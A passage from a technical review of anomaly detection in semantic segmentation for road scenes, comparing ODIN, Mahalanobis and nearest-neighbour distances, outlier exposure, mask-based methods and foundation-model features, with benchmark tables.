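| Road | 3 | 2 | $+5\varepsilon$ | $-\varepsilon$ |
| Crate | −4 | 0 | $+4\varepsilon$ | $+4\varepsilon$ |
| Sum | −1 | 2 | – | – |

Separate steps would raise the road's log-score by $\varepsilon$ more than the crate's, as ODIN requires. The shared step lowers the road's log-score and raises the crate's, so the crate gains $5\varepsilon$ relative to the road.

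Interference can also help. If we add a second road pixel with the same gradients as the first, the sums become 2 and 4. Both colour values then increase, so each road pixel gains $5\varepsilon$ and the crate loses $4\varepsilon$. The effect depends on which pixels have the largest combined gradient at each location, and it may differ between the middle of an object and its edge.

As with whole images, a confident prediction tends to have a small gradient at $T=1$, so boundary pixels, where predictions are less confident, can dominate the step in their neighbourhood. A high temperature largely prevents this.

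Chan and colleagues' formula moves each pixel by the gradient of its own score. Even if computed exactly, this wouldn't remove the interference, because all the pixels move at once and each pixel's score also depends on its neighbours. Avoiding interference completely would require a separate altered image for every pixel.

Bevandić and colleagues write that the step causes "complex pixel interactions" in segmentation that don't arise with whole images. Their version of ODIN improved only modestly on the MSP, and they left it out of their tables. They didn't test whether the interactions limited the improvement. The derivation proves that scores can interfere, but not that the interference is large enough to matter, and the step did slightly improve one of the density models in Fishyscapes. Computing a separate step for each of a few hundred pixels and comparing the results with those from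 the shared step would test the effect of interference directly and take little compute.

### Features that mix objects and classes

The Mahalanobis detector doesn't use the softmax, but each feature vector in a segmentation network depends on an area of the image around a pixel, not just the pixel itself. This area, called the receptive field, may contain both an unknown object and its background.

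As a simplified model, suppose the features near a crate are a mixture of a share $a$ of crate features and $1-a$ of average road features:

$$h = (1-a)\,\hat\mu_{\text{road}} + a\,h_{\text{crate}}$$

Mixing multiplies the displacement from the road mean by $a$, so it multiplies the squared Mahalanobis distance by $a^2$. If pure crate features have a squared distance of 100, an even mixture has 25 and a mixture with a quarter crate has about 6. Boundaries between known classes cause the opposite problem. If two classes share a covariance and their means are a squared distance of 100 apart, an even mixture of them is 25 from each mean, so a normal boundary looks as unusual as the half-mixed crate. Real networks don't mix features this simply, and the sources here don't measure how far mixing reduces the distance.

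The other suspected problem is that Mahalanobis distance relies on a single Gaussian for each class. "Building" covers brick houses, glass offices and much else, so its features may form several clusters. Suppose a class has two equal clusters along one feature, centred at −5 and 5, each with a variance of 1. The class as a whole has a mean of 0 and a variance of 26. An unknown object at 0 then has a distance of zero, although almost no training pixel is near it. A typical member of the class, at 5, has a squared distance of 0.96 and so looks less familiar than the unknown object.

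A nearest-neighbour distance avoids this error, because it compares a pixel with individual training examples. Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022), in *Far Away in the Deep Space*, stored 100,000 feature vectors from the training images and scored each position by its average distance to the closest three. They describe segmentation features as tied to their surroundings and highly varied within each class, but they give this as background and don't measure it. What they do measure is how the distance compares with the energy score on different networks. These are average precision figures:

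| Encoder | Road Anomaly, energy | Road Anomaly, nearest neighbours | StreetHazards, energy | StreetHazards, nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 28.6% | 27.8% | 23.9% | 15.3% |
| ConvNeXt-T (convolutional) | 40.0% | 40.9% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| MiT-B2 (transformer) | 69.6% | 72.6% | 16.1% | 37.3% |
| ViT-S (transformer) | 56.4% | 79.5% | 18.2% | 45.7% |

On the ResNet-50, the distance did worse than the energy score on both datasets, even when computed without fitting a Gaussian. On the ViT-S, it did far better. The choice of network therefore matters a great deal, and a more flexible description of the features isn't enough to make up for poor features.

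Results on Fishyscapes also suggest that a poor Gaussian fit is not the main problem. On the Lost & Found validation images, Jung and colleagues list an average precision of 4.1% for a nearest-neighbour density on a convolutional DeepLabV3+. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* reports 32.9% for the Mahalanobis detector on the same images, using a differently trained version of that network. If the Gaussian fit were the main problem, the nearest-neighbour method should have scored higher. The evidence is weak because the networks were trained differently, and a proper test would run both methods on the same features.

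Galesso and colleagues investigated why the encoders differ so much. When they varied the number of features, ConvNeXt did better with fewer than its default, while the ViT did best with its default, which was the same number. Dividing the features into groups that the network processes separately also helped. Transformers already do this with their attention heads, and adding a similar structure to ConvNeXt improved its detection. These tests used nearest neighbours, so the results may not carry over to Mahalanobis distance.

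Chan and colleagues give a more general reason for the dependence on the network. Whether a point lies in a low-density region depends on how the data are encoded, because a suitable reversible transformation can move an outlier into the middle of the training data. Rotating or stretching the features doesn't change the Mahalanobis distances if the mean and covariance are refitted, but a nonlinear transformation can completely change how points rank by distance. Training a network only to separate road from pavement doesn't ensure that it encodes a crate far from both.

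The feature map's low resolution may also reduce accuracy on small objects. Each position in the map covers a block of pixels, so a small obstacle may not completely fill any position. Galesso and colleagues attribute their method's weaker results on small obstacles to this, but they didn't test the explanation by varying the resolution separately.

### Confident mistakes

If a network gives an auto-rickshaw the same logits as a car, no score computed from those logits can distinguish them. This applies to the MSP, ODIN's temperature-scaled softmax score, the maximum logit and the standardised maximum logit. Nearly identical logits also give nearly identical scores.

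In Angus and colleagues' tests, an auto-rickshaw and a flooded road went undetected, and both come close to this case. The limitation follows from the mathematics, so it doesn't depend on these two examples.

A detector can still catch a mislabelled object if the network chose the label with low confidence. Angus and colleagues' network labelled two storage crates as road, but its confidence was low, so the crates stood out clearly in the MSP's score map.

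Confident mistakes also increase the number of false alarms at a fixed recall. Suppose 10% of anomalous pixels have an MSP above 99%. To catch 95% of the anomalous pixels, the threshold must be above 99%, so the detector also flags every ordinary pixel with an MSP of 99% or less, including most boundaries, shadows and distant objects. A high FPR95 can therefore result from a minority of anomalous pixels with very high MSPs, combined with ordinary pixels whose MSPs are slightly lower.

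Other parts of the network may still hold some information about these objects. Mutual information is computed from repeated runs instead of a single set of logits. It did well on auto-rickshaws with DeepLabV3+ but badly with PSPNet. In the example Angus and colleagues show, the auto-rickshaw got about the same score on both networks, but ordinary cars got lower scores on DeepLabV3+, which made the auto-rickshaw easier to distinguish from them. Because the results depend so much on the network, repeated runs aren't a reliable solution.

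Longer training may make detection worse. Galesso and colleagues observed that detection performance varied greatly during training and tended to peak before the segmentation loss had fully converged. They attribute the later decline to overconfidence. The checkpoint with the best segmentation may therefore be worse at detection than an earlier one.

None of these studies counted how many missed anomalies were confident mistakes, so the share of the accuracy loss that such mistakes cause is unknown. Angus and colleagues call for sorting failures into categories, starting by asking why a flooded road gets a low anomaly score when a harmless shadow gets a high one.

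## Changes that restore accuracy on segmentation

Training on outlier images transfers to segmentation better than ODIN or the original Mahalanobis detector. Methods based on feature distances have also become competitive, mainly because newer networks produce better features. Other methods score whole regions instead of single pixels, which avoids many false alarms at boundaries.

### A separate detector trained on ImageNet

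Bevandić and colleagues, whose version of ODIN improved only modestly on the MSP, trained a second network to separate road scenes from other images, using ImageNet's 1.28 million training images as outliers. They labelled every pixel of a driving image "ID" and every pixel of an ImageNet image "OOD", and the network minimised the usual two-class cross-entropy. Fences and walls both count as ID here, so uncertainty about which of the two a pixel shows doesn't affect the score.

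Many of the OOD labels are wrong, because ImageNet also contains cars and people. To limit the effect of these errors, Bevandić and colleagues trained on ID and OOD pixels equally often. About ten of ImageNet's thousand classes are kinds of car, so roughly one ImageNet image in a hundred shows a car, while nearly every driving image does. Most car pixels in training are therefore labeled ID.

The table gives average precision on WildDash, where every pixel of 15 images counts as an outlier. Five of the 15 are altered photographs of ordinary road scenes, and the last column excludes them.

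| Detector | Training images | All 15 | Without the altered 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Cityscapes | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| MSP | Cityscapes, WildDash | 19.3% | 17.6% |
| Learned confidence | Cityscapes | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Indoor classes count as OOD | four road and indoor datasets | 54.7% | 69.2% |
| Separate detector | Cityscapes, ImageNet | 24.8% | 32.1% |
| Separate detector | Vistas, ImageNet | 67.4% | 89.2% |
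| Separate detector | Cityscapes, WildDash, ImageNet | 71.4% | 96.2% |

The ID images need variety as much as the outliers do. Vistas covers more places, cameras and weather than Cityscapes. The detector trained on Cityscapes flagged 93.8% of the pixels in Vistas street scenes as OOD, probably because all the Cityscapes images come from the same camera. The detector trained on Vistas flagged only 0.01% of Cityscapes pixels.

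These results are for whole outlier images. On street scenes with an unfamiliar object in them, the same approach failed until Bevandić and colleagues changed the training data. They cut out ImageNet objects by their bounding boxes, resized each to 5% of a Vistas image and pasted it in at random. They also removed every Vistas training image that showed an animal, then tested on animals. These are again average precision figures:

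| Detector | Large pasted animals | Smaller pasted animals | Real animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 28.8% | 9.9% | 6.1% |
| Separate, trained on whole images | 13.1% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Separate, trained with pasted boxes | 87.9% | 78.6% | 25.6% |

The detector trained on whole images did worse than the MSP because its training images never contained a border between ID and OOD pixels. Pasting fixed this, but the score on real animals is much lower than on pasted ones. (There are only eight images of real animals, so that figure is imprecise.)

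### Entropy maximisation

Chan and colleagues avoided a second network by fine-tuning the segmentation network itself. Their entropy maximisation applies the outlier exposure (OE) objective at every pixel:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p_{i,y_i}(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log p_{i,c}(x')\Big]$$

Here $p_{i,c}$ is the probability of class $c$ at pixel $i$. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the outlier term has nine times the weight of the classification term, whereas in the original OE experiments it had half the weight of the classification term. Minimising the outlier term also maximises the softmax entropy. At test time the score is the entropy divided by $\log K$, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

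The outliers came from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. After removing small images and any that showed a Cityscapes class, Chan and colleagues had 46,751 left. Each epoch mixed 297 of these, chosen at random, with the 2,975 Cityscapes training images. Training lasted four epochs, so the network used at most 1,188 different outlier images.

They tested all the scores on DeepLabV3+. Lost and Found contains real obstacles, and the other set has objects pasted into Cityscapes scenes.

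| Score | Lost and Found, AuPRC / FPR95 | Pasted objects, AuPRC / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 27% / 32% | 17% / 21% |
| ODIN | 46% / 45% | 39% / 12% |
| Mahalanobis | 48% / 27% | 55% / 14% |
| Entropy | 46% / 35% | 28% / 18% |
| Entropy after outlier training | 76% / 9% | 81% / 5% |

DeepLabV3+ lost only one point of mIoU on Cityscapes. A weaker network, DualGCN, lost more, dropping from 80% to 76%, and its detection improved less, with AuPRC on Lost and Found rising from 36% to 51%.

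### Filtering out false regions

A low entropy threshold finds more objects but also produces thousands of false regions. Chan and colleagues therefore added a second step called meta classification. For each connected region above the threshold, they compute the mean and variance of the entropy and of other softmax measures, along with the region's size and shape. A logistic regression then uses these values to predict whether the region touches a real unknown object, and the method deletes the region if the prediction is negative.

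These are the counts on Lost and Found at an entropy threshold of 0.3:

| Network | False regions | Missed objects | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7,349 | 218 | 28% |
| Ordinary, filtered | 412 | 302 | 79% |
| Outlier-trained | 8,068 | 191 | 26% |
| Outlier-trained, filtered | 290 | 308 | 82% |

The paper's main result is a 52% reduction in errors, from 1,242 for the ordinary network at its best threshold to 598 for the full method. Most of this reduction comes from filtering with a logistic regression, which needs no retraining of the network and by itself lowers the ordinary network's errors to 714.

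The test favored the filter in two ways. Chan and colleagues used leave-one-out cross-validation to fit the filter on Lost and Found, the same dataset they tested it on. The dataset's 1,203 images show only 13 scenes, so the filter had almost certainly learned from other views of the same roads and obstacles. They also counted a detection as correct if it overlapped an object by a single pixel.

### Abstention and residual learning

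PEBAL, short for pixel-wise energy-biased abstention learning, appeared in 2022. It gives the network an extra output for abstaining, with probability $p_{\text{abs}}$, and trains it on street scenes with pasted COCO objects. Its main loss at an ordinary pixel is

$$-\log\Big(p_{y} + \frac{p_{\text{abs}}}{a}\Big)$$

where the penalty $a$ depends on the pixel's energy and is larger for familiar pixels. Suppose the correct class has a probability of 0.3 and abstention has 0.6. With $a=2$, abstaining earns half credit and the loss is 0.51. With $a=10$ the loss is 1.02, so the network has more reason to commit to a class. A further loss term pushes the energies of ordinary and outlier pixels apart, and energy is also the test score.

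Residual pattern learning (RPL), from 2023, protects segmentation accuracy by freezing the original network and adding a small block that adjusts the network's features. The block is trained to keep predictions unchanged at ordinary pixels and make them uncertain at outlier pixels. The frozen network still supplies the class labels, so the mIoU can't fall.

*OoDDINO* adds an object-level detector to a pixel-level method, RPL in this table, and uses different thresholds for different regions. That deals directly with the difficulty of finding one threshold that suits a whole scene. The paper gives these figures for Fishyscapes:

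| Method | Static (pasted), AP / FPR95 | Lost & Found (real), AP / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 27.4% / 11.7% | 56.6% / 11.2% |
| PEBAL | 92.1% / 1.5% | 58.8% / 4.8% |
| RPL | 92.5% / 0.9% | 70.6% / 2.5% |
| OoDDINO | 95.3% / 0.3% | 93.1% / 0.06% |

PEBAL more than triples the Mahalanobis detector's average precision on Static, the set with pasted objects, but barely exceeds it on the set with real ones. PEBAL trains on pasted objects, which probably helps it on Static, although the two sets also differ in the kind and size of their objects.

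I would treat the table's older baselines with caution. The table lists the MSP on Lost & Found with an average precision of 40.3% and an FPR95 of 10.4%, while *SegmentMeIfYouCan* reports an average precision of 5.6% and an FPR95 of 40.5%. The two columns may have been swapped.

### Judging regions instead of pixels

Mask-based networks such as Mask2Former first propose a set of regions, or masks, and then classify each mask as a whole. If mask $q$ has a score $P_q(c)$ for class $c$ and covers pixel $i$ to a degree $m_q(i)$ between 0 and 1, the evidence for class $c$ at that pixel is

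$$L_{i,c} = \sum_q P_q(c)\,m_q(i)$$

RbA ("rejected by all", 2023) flags a pixel when its score is low for every class. It passes each $L_{i,c}$ through a squashing function, sums the results over the classes and negates the sum.

Ignoring the squashing, suppose a pixel on the border between a car and the road belongs half to a confident "car" mask and half to a confident "road" mask. Its total evidence is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the same as in the middle of the car, so RbA treats it as familiar, although its MSP would be only 50%. If both masks cover a pixel on an unknown object to a degree of 0.1, its total is 0.2, and RbA flags it.

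Mask2Anomaly trains the same kind of network on outliers to widen the gap between the mask scores of known and unknown objects. Rai, Cermelli and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mask2Anomaly* that classifying pixels one at a time causes the uncertainty at boundaries and many of the false positives. The component scores reported in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) support this argument. Mask2Anomaly reaches an average component $F_1$ of 69.8% on RoadObstacle21, while the MSP, the Mahalanobis detector and standardised max logits all stay below 12%.

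However, a wrong mask can hide an entire object. Galesso and colleagues noticed that RbA's sharp outlines help with some small objects but also produce stark misses and false alarms. Another mask-based method in their comparison, M2F-EAM, has an average precision of 76.3% on the *SegmentMeIfYouCan* anomaly track, so it ranks most anomalous pixels well. But its FPR95 is 93.9%, which means that catching 95% of anomalous pixels also flags nearly all normal ones. A few objects hidden completely by masks of familiar classes would produce this pattern.

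*Segment Every Out of Distribution Object* (2024) turns the anomaly scores from an ordinary pixel-level detector into prompts for a segmentation model, which outlines the whole object. This avoids choosing a threshold for the score map. The paper reports average improvements of about 20% in IoU and 40% in mean $F_1$ over earlier methods.

### Feature distances with better features

Like the Mahalanobis detector, dense nearest neighbours measures distance from the training features, but it doesn't assume that those features are Gaussian. Galesso and colleagues found that its performance depends on which features it takes from a transformer. An attention layer compares positions using vectors called queries and keys, then combines vectors called values. Using any of these three instead of the transformer block's final output improved detection by about 20% on a ViT and 55% on a MiT.

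They also combined the distance $d_i$ with the energy $e_i$, after scaling both by their extremes on the training set:

$$S_i = \frac{d_i}{\max d} + \frac{e_i - \min e}{\max e - \min e}$$

On Road Anomaly with a ResNet-50, the FPR95 was 63.0% for energy, 54.7% for distance and 42.1% for the combination. On a ViT-S, the figures were 34.5%, 19.8% and 18.2%. The two scores evidently produce different errors on the ResNet, while on the ViT distance alone performs almost as well as the combination.

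The method leaves segmentation unchanged, but it must search the stored features at each position. Accuracy was still rising at a million stored vectors, but the search was already undesirably slow.

Galesso and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the transformer architecture. *SAFe* (2026) finds that pretraining matters more. It fits a normalizing flow, a neural network that models a probability density, to the features, much as Blum and colleagues did in 2019. Compared with features from ImageNet classifiers, those from DINOv3, an image model trained without labels, raised average precision by up to 49.9 percentage points and cut FPR95 by up to 33.2 points. These are averages over Road Anomaly and the two Fishyscapes sets. Enlarging a DINOv3 convolutional network added only half a point.

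The gain from DINOv3 suggests that poor features were a large part of why the 2019 density model did so badly on real photographs.

### The dispute over outlier data

Chan and colleagues favour outlier training in *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation*, but they concede that nobody can guarantee that a chosen outlier set represents all possible anomalies. Galesso and colleagues object more strongly that using outliers in training undermines the idea of a completely unknown object.

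One concern is that the training outliers may resemble the test anomalies. In the 2020 entropy paper, Chan and colleagues reply that their training and test sets are disjoint and were designed for different purposes, but they acknowledge that the test set includes dogs, which share visual features with the cats in COCO. Using disjoint sets prevents images from being repeated, but the test set can still contain kinds of object that are familiar from training.

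A network trained on pasted objects may also learn to detect the pasting itself. Bevandić and colleagues tested this by pasting familiar objects into street scenes, where a detector of unknown classes should ignore them. When they moved an object to another place in the same image, their best detector found the pasted pixels with an average precision of 19.7%, against 5.7% for the MSP. For Vistas objects pasted into Cityscapes scenes, the figures were 34.1% and 7.4%. They concluded that some of their detector's success came from recognising the pasting.

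Outlier training also helps on real photographs, where that shortcut isn't available. The clearest example is the entropy method's gain on Lost and Found, since the network architecture stayed the same. But the outliers have to be varied. Chan and colleagues found that the unlabelled objects in Cityscapes were too specific to that dataset, and detectors trained on them failed to generalise.

There is also a theoretical reply. Because a point's density depends on how the data are encoded, Chan and colleagues, in *Detecting and Learning the Unknown*, compare the density of ordinary data with that of a reference set of anomalies:

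$$I_{\text{rel}}(z) = -\log\frac{p(z)}{p_{\text{anom}}(z)}$$

A change of encoding multiplies the in-distribution and reference densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. A classifier trained to separate the two sets estimates this ratio. On this view, choosing a feature space for a distance score implicitly chooses a reference set, so even methods that use no outlier images make an assumption about outliers. I find this argument persuasive, but it doesn't show that COCO is the right reference set.

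Galesso and colleagues compared methods with and without outlier data on hidden test sets:

| Method | Outlier training | *SegmentMeIfYouCan* anomaly track, AP / FPR95 | Fishyscapes Lost & Found, AP / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL | yes | 49.1% / 40.8% | 44.2% / 7.6% |
| DenseHybrid | yes | 78.0% / 9.8% | 43.9% / 6.2% |
| RbA | no | 86.1% / 15.9% | – |
| Neighbours and energy, ViT-B | no | 88.9% / 11.4% | 62.2% / 8.9% |
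| Neighbours and energy, ViT-B | yes | – | 69.8% / 7.5% |

(DenseHybrid combines a density estimate with a learned probability of being an outlier.)

So outlier training isn't necessary for a good result, but the methods without it use newer networks, which makes them harder to compare fairly with the others. The last two rows are a better comparison because they use the same detector and type of network, and outlier training improved both measures.

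Whether a method uses "no outliers" is also a matter of degree. Galesso and colleagues started all their encoders from ImageNet weights, so the networks had already learned from photographs of animals and household objects. The much larger web collections used to train newer models surely contain most of the things in these tests.

### Foundation models and current results

Several methods now use features or descriptions from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained for general use. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* builds on Mask2Anomaly and improves its AuPRC on RoadAnomaly21 by 6.4 points.

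*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines a mask-based network with CLIP and uses spatial filtering to localise anomalies, without additional training. On the *SegmentMeIfYouCan* anomaly track it reports an AuPRC of 92.8% and an FPR95 of 2.9%, about the same as Maskomaly, an earlier training-free method. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, its average precision is 50.2 points higher than Maskomaly's. Adding text prompts for OOD objects, which gives the method some knowledge of outliers, brings average precision to 75.0%.

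The current leader is hard to identify. Wizwand, a website that collects published results, lists best AuPRC values of 96.3% on the anomaly track and 94.2% on the obstacle track of the benchmark by Chan and colleagues. Entropy maximisation scored 85.1% on the obstacle track in the original benchmark.

HyperAI's *Anomaly Detection On Fishyscapes L F* mixes results from Fishyscapes' public validation images with results from its hidden test images, and the two can differ greatly. PEBAL's average precision on Lost & Found is 44.2% on the test images but 58.8% in the OoDDINO table, whose figures appear to come from the validation images. OoDDINO's 93.1% therefore doesn't show that it beats a method that has only a test result.

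### Small objects, new roads and false alarms

Small objects are still harder to detect than large ones. The nearest-neighbour method with a ViT-B has an average precision of 88.9% on the anomaly track but 62.2% on Lost & Found, where the obstacles are small. Average precision also falls when anomalous pixels are rarer, so object size isn't the only cause of the gap. Galesso and colleagues suggest better upsampling of the coarse feature grid.

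Road conditions can affect detection accuracy as much as the choice of method. Even entropy maximisation's AuPRC on a wet road in sunlight was less than half its AuPRC on dark asphalt. Training on outlier images can teach a network about unfamiliar objects, but not what ordinary roads look like in conditions missing from its ID data. The obvious remedy is to train on more varied ID images, which helped considerably when Bevandić and colleagues switched from Cityscapes to Vistas.

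False alarms have become much rarer at the pixel level. In the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images, 0.23% of pixels are anomalous and 81.13% are ordinary. RPL has an FPR95 of 2.52%, meaning that it flags 2.52% of ordinary pixels when its threshold is set to catch 95% of anomalous ones. At that threshold, only about 10% of the flagged pixels are anomalous. With OoDDINO's reported FPR95 of 0.06%, that share rises to about 82%. The images come from just 12 scenes with seven kinds of obstacle, so this result is weak evidence of how well OoDDINO would work in a new city.

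The results look worse when counted by object. Mask2Anomaly's average $F_1$ on obstacles is close to 70%, and at any single threshold, an $F_1$ of 70% means about 86 misses and false alarms combined for every 100 objects found. Even after filtering, entropy maximisation left 290 false regions in 1,203 images, about one for every four images, and missed 308 objects. A car that braked for every false region would stop far too often, and raising the threshold to prevent this would make it miss more real obstacles.
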